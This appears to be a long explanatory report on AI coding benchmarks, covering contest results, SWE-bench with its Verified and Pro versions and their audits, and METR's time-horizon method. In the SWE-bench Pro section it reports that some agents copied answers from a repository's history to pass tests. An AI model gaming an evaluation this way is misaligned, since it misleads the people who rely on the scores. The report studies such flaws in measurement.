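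The simulation allowed ten submissions per problem and gave the models slightly more feedback than people get during a contest. However, for each problem o3 solved, the researchers gave it the median score of the people who had solved the same problem, rather than a score based on its actual speed.

For o3's rating, the researchers generated 1,162 programs per problem and used a learned scoring function to decide which to submit. On one hard problem from December 2023, only six of the 1,162 were correct. Ten programs picked at random would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, but the program that o3's system ranked first was correct. Codex had been weak at choosing among its own programs, but here the selection worked well enough to solve a problem with a very low pass@1. o3 also tested its own work, often by writing a slow but simple program for the same problem and checking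 that both gave the same answers on small inputs.

Results from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main programming contest for secondary-school students, also show the value of choosing well among generated programs. Contestants get six problems over two five-hour days, with up to 100 points each and partial credit for solving easier cases, and may submit 50 programs per problem. In 2024 o1-ioi took part under these rules, generating 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, and scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile. Choosing the 50 submissions at random would have scored 156. When OpenAI's researchers later raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the system scored 362, just above the gold-medal line of about 360. It had therefore already generated programs good enough for a gold medal but had failed to select them for its 50 submissions. o3 later scored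 396 on the same problems with 50 submissions per problem, chosen from about 1,000 programs for each.

### Past the best human contestants

In 2025, OpenAI's system came sixth at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) when ranked against the 330 human contestants. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025) reports that the system had the contestants' time limit and their limit of 50 submissions per problem, and that OpenAI used a group of general-purpose models rather than a model trained for the event.

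The World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) followed in September. University teams of three share one computer and have five hours to solve 12 problems. They get no partial credit, and each wrong submission on a problem they eventually solve adds a time penalty. OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems, and the best human team solved 11. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted in Willison (2025), said the first submission was correct on 11 problems, and the hardest took nine submissions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10. Google DeepMind (2025) describes several copies of the model each proposing a solution, running it, and revising it based on all the attempts. Both companies ran their systems alongside the contest, and TechSpot notes that neither officially entered.

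The margins grew in 2026. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan, which OpenAI sponsored, an OpenAI system played an exhibition match against some of the world's best competitive programmers. It solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The system was a single model with a small amount of software that let it use more computing power, and it had no internet access. The two hardest problems took it hours, although it had usually finished earlier AtCoder contests in under an hour.

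A system from the chip company NVIDIA then outscored every human contestant at the IOI in August, which had 375 contestants according to *IOI 2026* (Zhong, 2026). The system scored 535 out of 600, compared with 498 for the best contestant and 361 for a gold medal. Ficek and colleagues, who built it, ran it during the contest, before the problems were public, so it cannot have memorised the answers. They kept to the official time and submission limits and gave it no internet access, but the IOI did not supervise the run or include it in the rankings.

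The system worked in five rounds. In each of the first four, it wrote 200 programs per problem, submitted ten that differed from one another, and used their scores to guide the next round. In the last round, it wrote 1,000 and submitted ten more. In total, it wrote 1,800 programs per problem, using up to 760 of NVIDIA's most powerful chips. The researchers say that this is not a comparison of equal resources. In five later runs of a simpler version, scores ranged from 495 to 546, so the lowest-scoring run would have finished just behind the top contestant.

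Models score much lower with a single attempt. On the 2025 problems, an earlier version of NVIDIA's model averaged 304 points with one program per problem, and 502 after all five rounds. In *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026), GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each of a selection of IOI tasks, at medium reasoning effort. It scored below the average contestant on every task but one. The contestants had five hours for three tasks and could submit 50 times, so the result is weak evidence of what GPT-5.5 could do under contest conditions, and is closer to what someone gets by pasting in a problem and taking the first reply.

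The computing needed has since fallen a lot. In November 2026, Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) listed Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra at 100% on its set of IOI problems, with each test costing $5 to $7 and taking about half an hour. This kind of problem no longer separates the leading models. Past IOI problems are public, so the models may have memorized some solutions. Memorization is unlikely to be the main reason for the scores, though, because AI systems had already beaten the best human contestants on unseen problems that summer.

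### What a contest leaves out

HumanEval is much easier than the IOI, but neither tests most of the criteria for senior-level work. Both are meant to state each task in full, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can handle unclear requests.

The model also starts with an empty file or the first lines of a function, whereas in SWE-bench it has to find its way around thousands of files that other people wrote. Nobody will have to maintain the result. Jain and colleagues list debugging, documentation, writing tests and understanding existing code as parts of software engineering that code-writing benchmarks miss. LiveCodeBench added tasks for some of these, such as repairing a faulty program after seeing the error, but each task involves only one short, self-contained program.

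OpenAI's results suggest that skill at contest problems is only loosely connected to skill at project work. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports both Codeforces ratings and scores on HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 tasks that involve building features in applications with several files. GPT-4o completed about 51% of the Astra tasks on the first attempt, o1-preview 61% and o1 64%. Reasoning training improved results on both, but the step from o1-preview to o1 raised the model from the 62nd to the 89th percentile of Codeforces contestants and added only three percentage points on Astra.

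## Fixing reported faults in real software projects: SWE-bench

Most programming work is done on existing software. When someone reports a fault, a developer has to find the cause and fix it without breaking anything else. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned 2,294 such fixes and small additions into a benchmark. Scores on a later version became standard in announcements of new models.

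### From a fault report to a verdict

The tasks come from GitHub, where open-source projects keep their code in repositories, folders with a record of every change. Users report faults or ask for features by opening an "issue". A developer with a fix submits it as a "pull request", and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official version.

Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They selected merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix, and kept the 2,294 pull requests that made at least one failing test pass.

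For each task, the model gets the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and must produce a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and add. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group, which the model does not see, failed on the old code and should pass now that the fault is fixed. Tests in the second group passed before and must still pass, which catches patches that break something else. A patch counts as a solution only if every test passes.

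One task comes from Sphinx, a program that produces documentation from comments in Python code. Sphinx has a setting that changes how it lists a function's parameters. A user reported that, with the setting on, a section headed "Other Parameters" came out in the wrong format. The report included an example and pointed to the code the user suspected. In the developers' fix, the function for that section checks the setting, then does the same as the function for ordinary parameters.

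The researchers gave this task to SWE-Llama, an open model they had trained for such repairs, along with the full contents of the files that needed changing. The model edited the right function, but wrote the code as though the setting were always on. One test runs Sphinx with the setting off and compares the documentation it produces with the correct version. That test failed, so the task counted as unsolved, even though the patch may have fixed the problem in the report.

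The models of 2023 could not take in a whole repository, which averaged 438,000 lines of code excluding tests. A keyword search therefore chose which files to show them, and they had to reply with a finished patch. Claude 2 did best, solving 1.96% of the tasks. The search often found none of the relevant files, but this explains only a little of the low score. Claude 2 still solved only 4.8% when the researchers supplied the right files, and 5.9% when they cut those files down to the lines around the real fix.

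### Better models and better scaffolds

Scores rose from 2% to over 95% in less than three years:

| Date | Task set | System | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Full set, 2,294 tasks | Claude 2, single reply | 2.0% |
| May 2024 | Full set | GPT-4 Turbo in the SWE-agent scaffold | 12.5% |
| August 2024 | Full set | Best system on the public leaderboard | 20% |
| August 2024 | Verified, 500 tasks | GPT-4o in the best open-source scaffold | 33.2% |
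| November 2025 | Verified | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% |
| April 2026 | Verified | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% |
| June 2026 | Verified | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% |

The score for Opus 4.5 comes from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5 With Enhanced Coding Capabilities*, and R&D World collected the two 2026 scores from Anthropic's own reports. Scores rose because of better models, better scaffolds and a change to a cleaner set of tasks, and a few experiments allow separate estimates of each effect.

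In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) kept the model the same and changed the scaffold. GPT-4 Turbo had solved 1.3% of the full set with a single reply, and it solved 12.5% in their scaffold, also called SWE-agent. The scaffold gives the model a small set of commands designed for it, shows a file 100 lines at a time, and returns at most 50 search results. After each edit, it checks the code for errors such as bad syntax. If it finds one, it discards the edit and shows the model the error.

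Some of that gain came from letting the model act and see results. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of 300 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.7% with a single reply, 11% with an ordinary command line and 18% with SWE-agent. Tool design also affected the score. When Yang and colleagues tried a search command that showed matches one by one, the score fell to 12%, below the 15.7% achieved with no special search command. The model tended to page through every match, using up its budget. Other groups did better with their own scaffolds, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives a range of 2.7% to 28.3% for GPT-4 on Lite.

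The scaffold can change which model scores higher. On the full set, Claude 3 Opus scored 3.8% and GPT-4 Turbo 1.3% when each gave a single reply, but in SWE-agent Claude 3 Opus scored 10.5% and GPT-4 Turbo 12.5%. Yang and colleagues developed SWE-agent using GPT-4 Turbo, which may have given that model an advantage.

In one comparison that kept the scaffold unchanged, better models alone doubled the score in a little over a year. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) uses results from five models that Epoch AI ran in the same scaffold on 95 of the Verified tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, produced passing patches for 30 of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, for 63. In most of the companies' own results, the model's effect can't be separated from the scaffold's, because each company picks its own scaffold. Independent results have a similar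 problem, because scaffolds change over time. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch made major improvements to its scaffold in February 2026.

### Tasks that a correct fix could not pass

The task set changed in August 2024 because many of the original tasks were unfair. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user reported that a function ignored its `copy` option. A developer could reasonably respond by making the option work. But the project's maintainers had decided to retire it, and the test passes only if the program shows a warning with the exact wording they had agreed on in a discussion that the model could not read.

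OpenAI hired 93 developers with Python experience to look for such problems in 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers judged each task, and one serious objection was enough to remove it. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In all, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and chose 500 of the rest, which it and the original researchers released as SWE-bench Verified.

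GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the full set to 33.2% on Verified. The new set was somewhat easier: by developers' estimates, fewer than 10% of its tasks would take an experienced engineer over an hour, compared with about 22% of the original tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that the unfair tasks had lowered the earlier scores. The time estimates assume the engineer can find the solution. OpenAI did not measure how many of the tasks a typical engineer would solve, so Verified has no human baseline.

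### OpenAI gives up Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to contamination and to faulty tests that remained after the 2024 review.

The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the remaining tasks were responsible. It took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too strict. One task is to make a diagram tool read the type labels in Python code, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses any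 other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description left out. For example, the description of a task from the mathematics library SymPy covers one fault, but the tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

The 59.4% applies only to the difficult tasks that OpenAI chose to audit. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark.

OpenAI first noticed contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that it considered almost impossible. The tests for one task require a new option called `edit_only` in the web framework Django, which the request doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned that Django had added an option of that name around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about the tasks, with up to 15 exchanges for each. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from one of the fixes word for word, and Gemini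 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and fix when given only the task's ID.

OpenAI had a commercial interest here, since Anthropic held the record on Verified at the time. Still, the transcripts are good evidence that models from all three companies had seen at least some of the answers, though they don't show how much this raised the models' scores. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues had looked for a similar effect by comparing models' results on faults from before 2023 with their results on later ones, and found little difference for most models.

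If no model could legitimately pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. Claude Mythos 5 has since scored 95.5%, so it must have passed around 60 of them or more. It may have reproduced fixes from its training data, or it may have inferred the unstated requirements from the surrounding code, which would mean the tasks were more solvable than the reviewers thought. The score alone doesn't show which happened. Verified is also close to saturation. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", although it has also published a review that judged the benchmark's error rate relatively low.

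### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had released in September 2025, as the replacement. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. The reference fixes average 107 lines across four files, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in Verified need only one or two changed lines. To limit contamination, the researchers used open-source projects whose licences make companies wary of training on them, and bought private code from startups. They published 731 tasks.

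Deng and colleagues also tried to prevent failures like the one involving `get_annotation`. Each task comes with a list of written requirements and, where necessary, the names the tests expect. As a result, they say, the benchmark measures whether a model can carry out a detailed request, not whether it can resolve an unclear one.

When SWE-Bench Pro launched, the best models scored far lower on it than on Verified. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) reports 23.3% for GPT-5 and 23.1% for Claude Opus 4.1 on the public tasks. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports 4.9% for GPT-4o in the same scaffold, another sign of how much the models themselves had improved. Scores on the startups' private code were lower, at 17.8% for Opus 4.1 and 14.9% for GPT-5. Models cannot have memorised that code from the internet, but it may also be harder to work with, so the lower scores are only weak evidence of contamination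 in the public tasks.

By June 2026, Mythos 5 had reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, Fable 5 80.0%, Opus 4.8 69.2% and GPT-5.5 58.6%, according to R&D World. OpenAI later described this as a rise from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That exaggerates how much the models improved, because 23.3% was not GPT-5's best score. Deng and colleagues also report 41.8% for it, still using SWE-agent. They mention runs capped at $2, and a similar cap may explain the lower score.

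Complaints about Pro began the day after OpenAI recommended it. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Claude. The most common fault was overly lenient tests. One task is to let people join a web forum with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supply an email address. Another task has a test that wrongly expects "false" when checking whether 3 "is not one of" 5, 3.14159 and 4, so a correct program fails.

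OpenAI's own audit followed on July 8, 2026, according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated those tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 of them broken. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. The deeper reviews covered only tasks that the filter had flagged, so they could have missed other broken ones.

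Tests that are too strict lower scores by failing good work, and tests that are too lenient raise them by passing incomplete work. The engineers named lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. So adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not correct a score of 80%.

Some agents also found the answers in a repository's history, which can contain the later fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from there. Hamin and Edelman had rarely found this on Verified, but that doesn't show how common it was on Pro. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific AI model, describes tests that used a modified version of the official Pro set-up, in which agents could not read the answers in the project history. Scores from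 the modified version are not strictly comparable with scores from the original.

### Patches that passed the tests and maintainers would reject

METR's study asked the people who look after the code whether they would accept patches that had passed the tests.

Two maintainers from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 Verified tasks, without being told who or what had written each one. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers either accepted each patch or asked for changes, and gave a reason. METR told them to ignore missing tests, since nobody had instructed the agents to write any.

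Maintainers disagree, and projects change their standards, so a rejection does not always mean that a patch is bad. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores from maintainers were 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. METR counted every patch that failed the tests as a rejection, which could have been unfair to the models. When it had maintainers review some of these failures, covering 27 issues, they found a valid patch for only one.

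The reasons for rejection ranged from poor style to patches that broke other code or did not fix the reported problem. The last two are more serious because they mean the software was wrong in ways the tests had missed. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its rejected patches worked and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind Anthropic's models.

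METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review. The human patches in the comparison were the versions that projects had already merged. METR thinks better instructions might have solved many of the quality problems. The reviewers also lacked the automatic checks they normally use. The gap varied from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

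The finding is therefore strong evidence about unrevised patches by models from 2024 and 2025, but much weaker evidence about those by models from late 2026. METR found only weak signs that acceptance by maintainers was improving more slowly than test scores. Still, maintainers would have sent back half of the patches that passed the tests, even though the jobs were small, with human fixes changing only about 17 lines on average. METR's time horizon also depends heavily on whether patches are judged by tests or by maintainers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on these tasks, it was about 50 minutes by the tests and 8 minutes by the maintainers.

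### How much of a senior engineer's job this covers

Fixing a fault in an unfamiliar codebase is real engineering, and the agent has to get from the report to the patch without help. Success is therefore some evidence that it can work independently on short tasks. However, the agent gets no credit for stopping to ask a question, which would have been sensible in the scikit-learn task about the `copy` option.

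Tasks in Verified are far smaller than the weeks of work that the senior standard calls for. Deng and colleagues estimate that tasks in Pro may take a professional hours or days. Both benchmarks are poor tests of handling unclear requests because their makers deliberately removed ambiguity, discarding vague tasks from Verified and adding requirements to tasks in Pro.

A newer benchmark, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), leaves more decisions to the model. Working engineers wrote its 100 tasks specifically for the benchmark, drawing on 87 open-source projects. The typical request is 148 words long, and the typical reference solution changes 471 lines. Graders award partial credit, but some criteria are compulsory because a maintainer would refuse to merge code that didn't meet them. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, too small a difference to rank one above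 the other, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5%. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs, so the models were less reliable than these averages suggest. Pigott chose the tasks because they were difficult for current models, so the scores don't show how often a model would succeed on an ordinary request.

Senior engineers also do work that doesn't start with a fault report. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* separately measures how well agents understand a large codebase, write tests and reorganise code without changing what it does. The questions about codebases require the agent to run the software and trace what happens across several files. In Scale Labs' first results, the best models fully answered about 30% of these questions.

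SWE-bench does not measure responsibility for code over time, because each task ends once the tests have run. Jimenez and colleagues compared patches in 2023 and noticed that human developers often improved the structure of the surrounding code and prevented future faults while fixing the reported one. The models made the smallest change that seemed to solve the problem. Both kinds of patch get the same score if they pass the tests.

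## Measuring tasks by how long people take: METR's time horizon

In March 2025 METR proposed measuring tasks by the time skilled people need to complete them. This scale works for both GPT-2, which had no chance of fixing any of the faults in SWE-bench, and current models, which CoQA can't usefully measure. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the leading models' 50% time horizon, the length of task at which they succeed half the time, had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

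### Tasks from one second to thirty hours

The researchers used 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST, METR's own collection, supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between a minute and 30 hours each. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research projects that should take an expert about eight hours each. In one, the order of a language model's word representations has been scrambled, and the participant has to restore as much of the model's performance as possible.

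The oldest models failed every task in those two collections, so METR wrote 66 one-step tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. In one, the model sees a list of four files, including `credentials.txt` and `installation_notes.txt`, and has to choose the one most likely to contain a password. METR ran no models on these tasks while drafting them, so it could not choose questions to suit a particular result.

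Kwa and colleagues give five examples from across the range:

| Task | Time for people |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script (a file of commands) from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up simple facts on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix an error in the input files for a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Work out from example files how to convert data to another format, and write a Python script that does it | 56 minutes |
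| Speed up a tool for testing trades on past data, aiming for a factor of 30, by writing custom code for a graphics processor (GPU) | 8 hours |

The close substitute that METR had to use for GPT-3 got 65% of the one-step tasks right and none of the HCAST tasks. o3 completed 65% of the HCAST tasks and 40% of RE-Bench. METR could not have measured both models with either the one-step tasks or HCAST alone.

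A program scores every task. Some tasks produce a number, such as a running speed, which METR converts to a pass or a fail. On RE-Bench, an agent passes if it matches the average score of people who worked on the task for seven to nine hours.

### Timing the people

People made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. For HCAST and RE-Bench, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience. They worked in the same software environment as the agents and could earn bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR's own staff did the one-step tasks in a special web application, because the usual set-up adds several seconds or more to each measurement.

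METR normally sets a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by people who completed it successfully. If two people finish in one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean limits the effect of one very slow person. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, METR used its researchers' estimates instead.

People succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and METR ignored the failures when it calculated task lengths. It argues that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Some lacked a particular skill or seem to have got bored, and the pay scheme rewarded giving up early and moving on to an easier task. David Rein, one of the paper's authors, adds in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP that a success proves somebody can do the task in that time, whereas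 a failure could mean many things. Ignoring failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are if mostly fast people finish them.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the contractors, this time counting failures. It was about an hour and a half, although METR was willing to pay them for up to eight hours per task. The researchers think the pay scheme made this figure artificially low, so o3's longer horizon of 110 minutes is poor evidence that o3 was better than the contractors.

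### From pass rates to a time horizon

Each model tried each task about eight times, in most cases with a simple scaffold that gave it Python and a command line. METR then fitted a curve to each model's results:

p = σ((log h − log t) × β), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted probability of success on a task that takes people time t. Fitting chooses h and β for each model to make its actual successes and failures as likely as possible. β controls how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. h is the 50% time horizon because when t equals h, the difference between the logarithms is zero, so p = σ(0) = 1/2.

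Suppose a model has h = 120 minutes and β = 0.86. The formula, with natural logarithms, gives these predictions:

| Time for people | log h − log t | Multiplied by 0.86 | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 1.61 | 1.38 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 16 hours | −2.08 | −1.79 | 14% |

This model's 80% time horizon is therefore 24 minutes. METR's (2026) analysis of the method gives the general formula, h × (1/4)^(1/β), so a steeper curve puts the 80% horizon closer to the 50% horizon.

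METR gives less weight to tasks that resemble one another. In a family of n similar tasks, each has a weight of 1/√n, so nine versions of a crossword puzzle count as much as three unrelated tasks. METR's overall method borrows from item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, but measures each task's difficulty by how long people take instead of estimating it from the models' results.

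A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length clearly makes some of these tasks much harder for it.

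The curve also fits badly for very short tasks. It predicts almost certain success on them, but models occasionally fail, which makes the fitted curve shallower. In its 2026 analysis, METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the altered results were strictly better. The drop was substantial only for this model, whose horizon was the closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

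### A doubling every seven months

GPT-2's time horizon was 2 seconds. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 reached about 9 minutes, o1 reached 39 minutes and o3 reached 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the leading models' horizons and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

Comparing only GPT-2 and o3 gives a similar doubling time. The time horizon grew from 2 seconds to 110 minutes in about 2,250 days. That is a factor of 3,300, or nearly 12 doublings, so it doubled every 193 days. METR (2026) later got 196 days using a larger task suite and the old estimates for the earliest models.

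The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. In early 2025, the best models succeeded almost every time on tasks that take people less than four minutes, and less than 10% of the time on tasks that take more than about four hours. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that this is why models that beat experts in exams were still unreliable assistants. They had the knowledge for each step but struggled to carry out many steps in sequence.

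METR has more confidence in the rate of growth than in any one model's horizon. Tasks that take people equally long vary a great deal in how hard they are for models, so choosing tasks that were unusually easy for models would raise every model's horizon. But if all the horizons were twice as long as they should be, the rate of growth would still be the same.

For the same reason, errors in the level of the time horizon have little effect on forecasts. At the 2025 rate, o1 was about eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away from a horizon of one working month (167 hours). Kwa and colleagues calculate that if o1's true horizon were half as long, this would delay the milestone by only 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, the delay would be 4.8 years. Even a tenfold error in the horizons would shift the forecast by only 3.3 doublings, or about two years.

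Individual values are much less certain. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks were estimated to take people between one and four hours, the range that the best models passed through in 2025. A few tasks could therefore noticeably change a model's position. In a list of limitations that METR (2026) published, Kwa himself sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

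It was also unclear whether growth had sped up. o3 was well above the long-run trend line, and the models from 2024 onwards fitted a doubling time of about four months better than one of seven months. But the researchers had only seven leading models from that period, so they put little confidence in the faster trend. Their central forecast for a one-month horizon was mid-2029, or around 2027 if the faster trend continued.

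### How the failures changed

The researchers also read the records of some failed attempts, 31 by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, and sorted them by cause:

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an action that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task or submitting too early | 8 | 16 |
| Faulty reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
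| Other | 1 | 1 |

o1 completed more of the easy tasks, so its failures come from harder ones, and that may be why it gave up early so often. The drop in repeated mistakes is harder to explain that way. In one run, GPT-4 Turbo misplaced a backslash in a Python file and never managed to fix it, despite many attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got into a similar tangle while editing a file, but eventually rewrote the whole file from scratch. Recovering from mistakes matters more as tasks get longer, because there are more chances to make one.

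All the models were still bad at noticing what they did not know. In one task, the instructions told agents where to find the documentation for a service they had to use, but they typically guessed at the commands and opened the documentation only after getting an error. They also struggled when they had no tests or other easy way to check an answer. A senior engineer has to recognize gaps in their own knowledge and check work without tests, and do both without being told.

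### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors to find out whether the tasks' tidiness made the models look more capable than they are. A task gets a point for each factor that applies, such as a high risk of an irreversible mistake, an environment that changes while the agent works, or partly hidden scoring criteria. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. The researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

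Models did worse on messier tasks than their length would predict, and each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. But models improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks. Among tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and tidier halves between January 2023 and May 2025.

This is decent evidence that moderate messiness does not slow progress. It doesn't show what happens on work that would score 12, because METR had no such tasks. The 8-point penalty may also be too high for other generations of models, since the researchers chose the factors partly because they expected models of the time to struggle with them.

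In a small experiment, METR deliberately made one task messier. The original task asks for a fact from "the AR report", which is somewhere in a set of folders. It took people 24 minutes, and o1 succeeded 34% of the time. METR then gave the files and folders meaningless names and stopped naming the report in the question. People now took 53 minutes, more than twice as long, but o1's success rate rose to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. Without a name to search for, it looked more widely.

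### Contractors and maintainers

When METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, the time horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024's models on METR's own tasks. Much of the difference probably comes from the time estimates. Developers had estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR counted a fix of "under 15 minutes" as 3.9 minutes, but when its contractors tried four of these, they needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two tasks estimated at one to four hours did take two to three hours each.

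Underestimating how long short tasks take people lowers the horizons of weak models, which can complete few longer tasks. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of less than a minute on SWE-bench Verified and more than six minutes on METR's tasks, while o1 had a horizon of 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 39 minutes on METR's tasks. Because the weak models' horizons on SWE-bench Verified are too low, growth on that benchmark looks faster than it was.

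In a third check, METR used five recent issues from its own software, which the models could not have seen in training. Its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code:

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes, with a fix that still needed changes |
| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes, on a slightly different version |
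| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes |

Issue 11 only involved adding simple comments to ten Python files, yet GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 failed to complete it in about 30 attempts. Across the whole set of issues, the models did roughly as well as the contractors' times would predict, and much worse than the maintainers' times would. The contractors were often unfamiliar with the project's tools, while the models knew the tools but struggled to work within a large existing codebase.

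METR therefore advises reading a two-hour horizon as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. At the ratios in this small sample, a task that takes a contractor an hour would take a maintainer between 3 and 12 minutes. Senior engineers usually work on software they know well, so a horizon measured in contractor hours overstates how much of their time a model could save.

### Whether time measures difficulty

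Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis make the most basic objection in their post *The latest AI scaling graph*. They praise the tasks but think the graph's vertical axis makes little sense. The time it takes to count the words in a passage, for example, depends almost entirely on how long the passage is. They argue that one reasonable set of counting and question-answering tasks could take people 30 seconds on average and another could take 20 minutes, with GPT-4 succeeding on half of each. GPT-4's horizon of a few minutes would then reflect the choice of tasks.

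METR has not replied to this post directly, but some of its other publications are relevant to the argument. METR excludes work that splits easily into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. That rule would cover most word counting. Rein explained on AXRP that ordinary benchmarks already test how much expertise a problem needs, and models do well on those. Time is a rough stand-in for the number of actions a task requires, and models were weak at tasks that require many actions.

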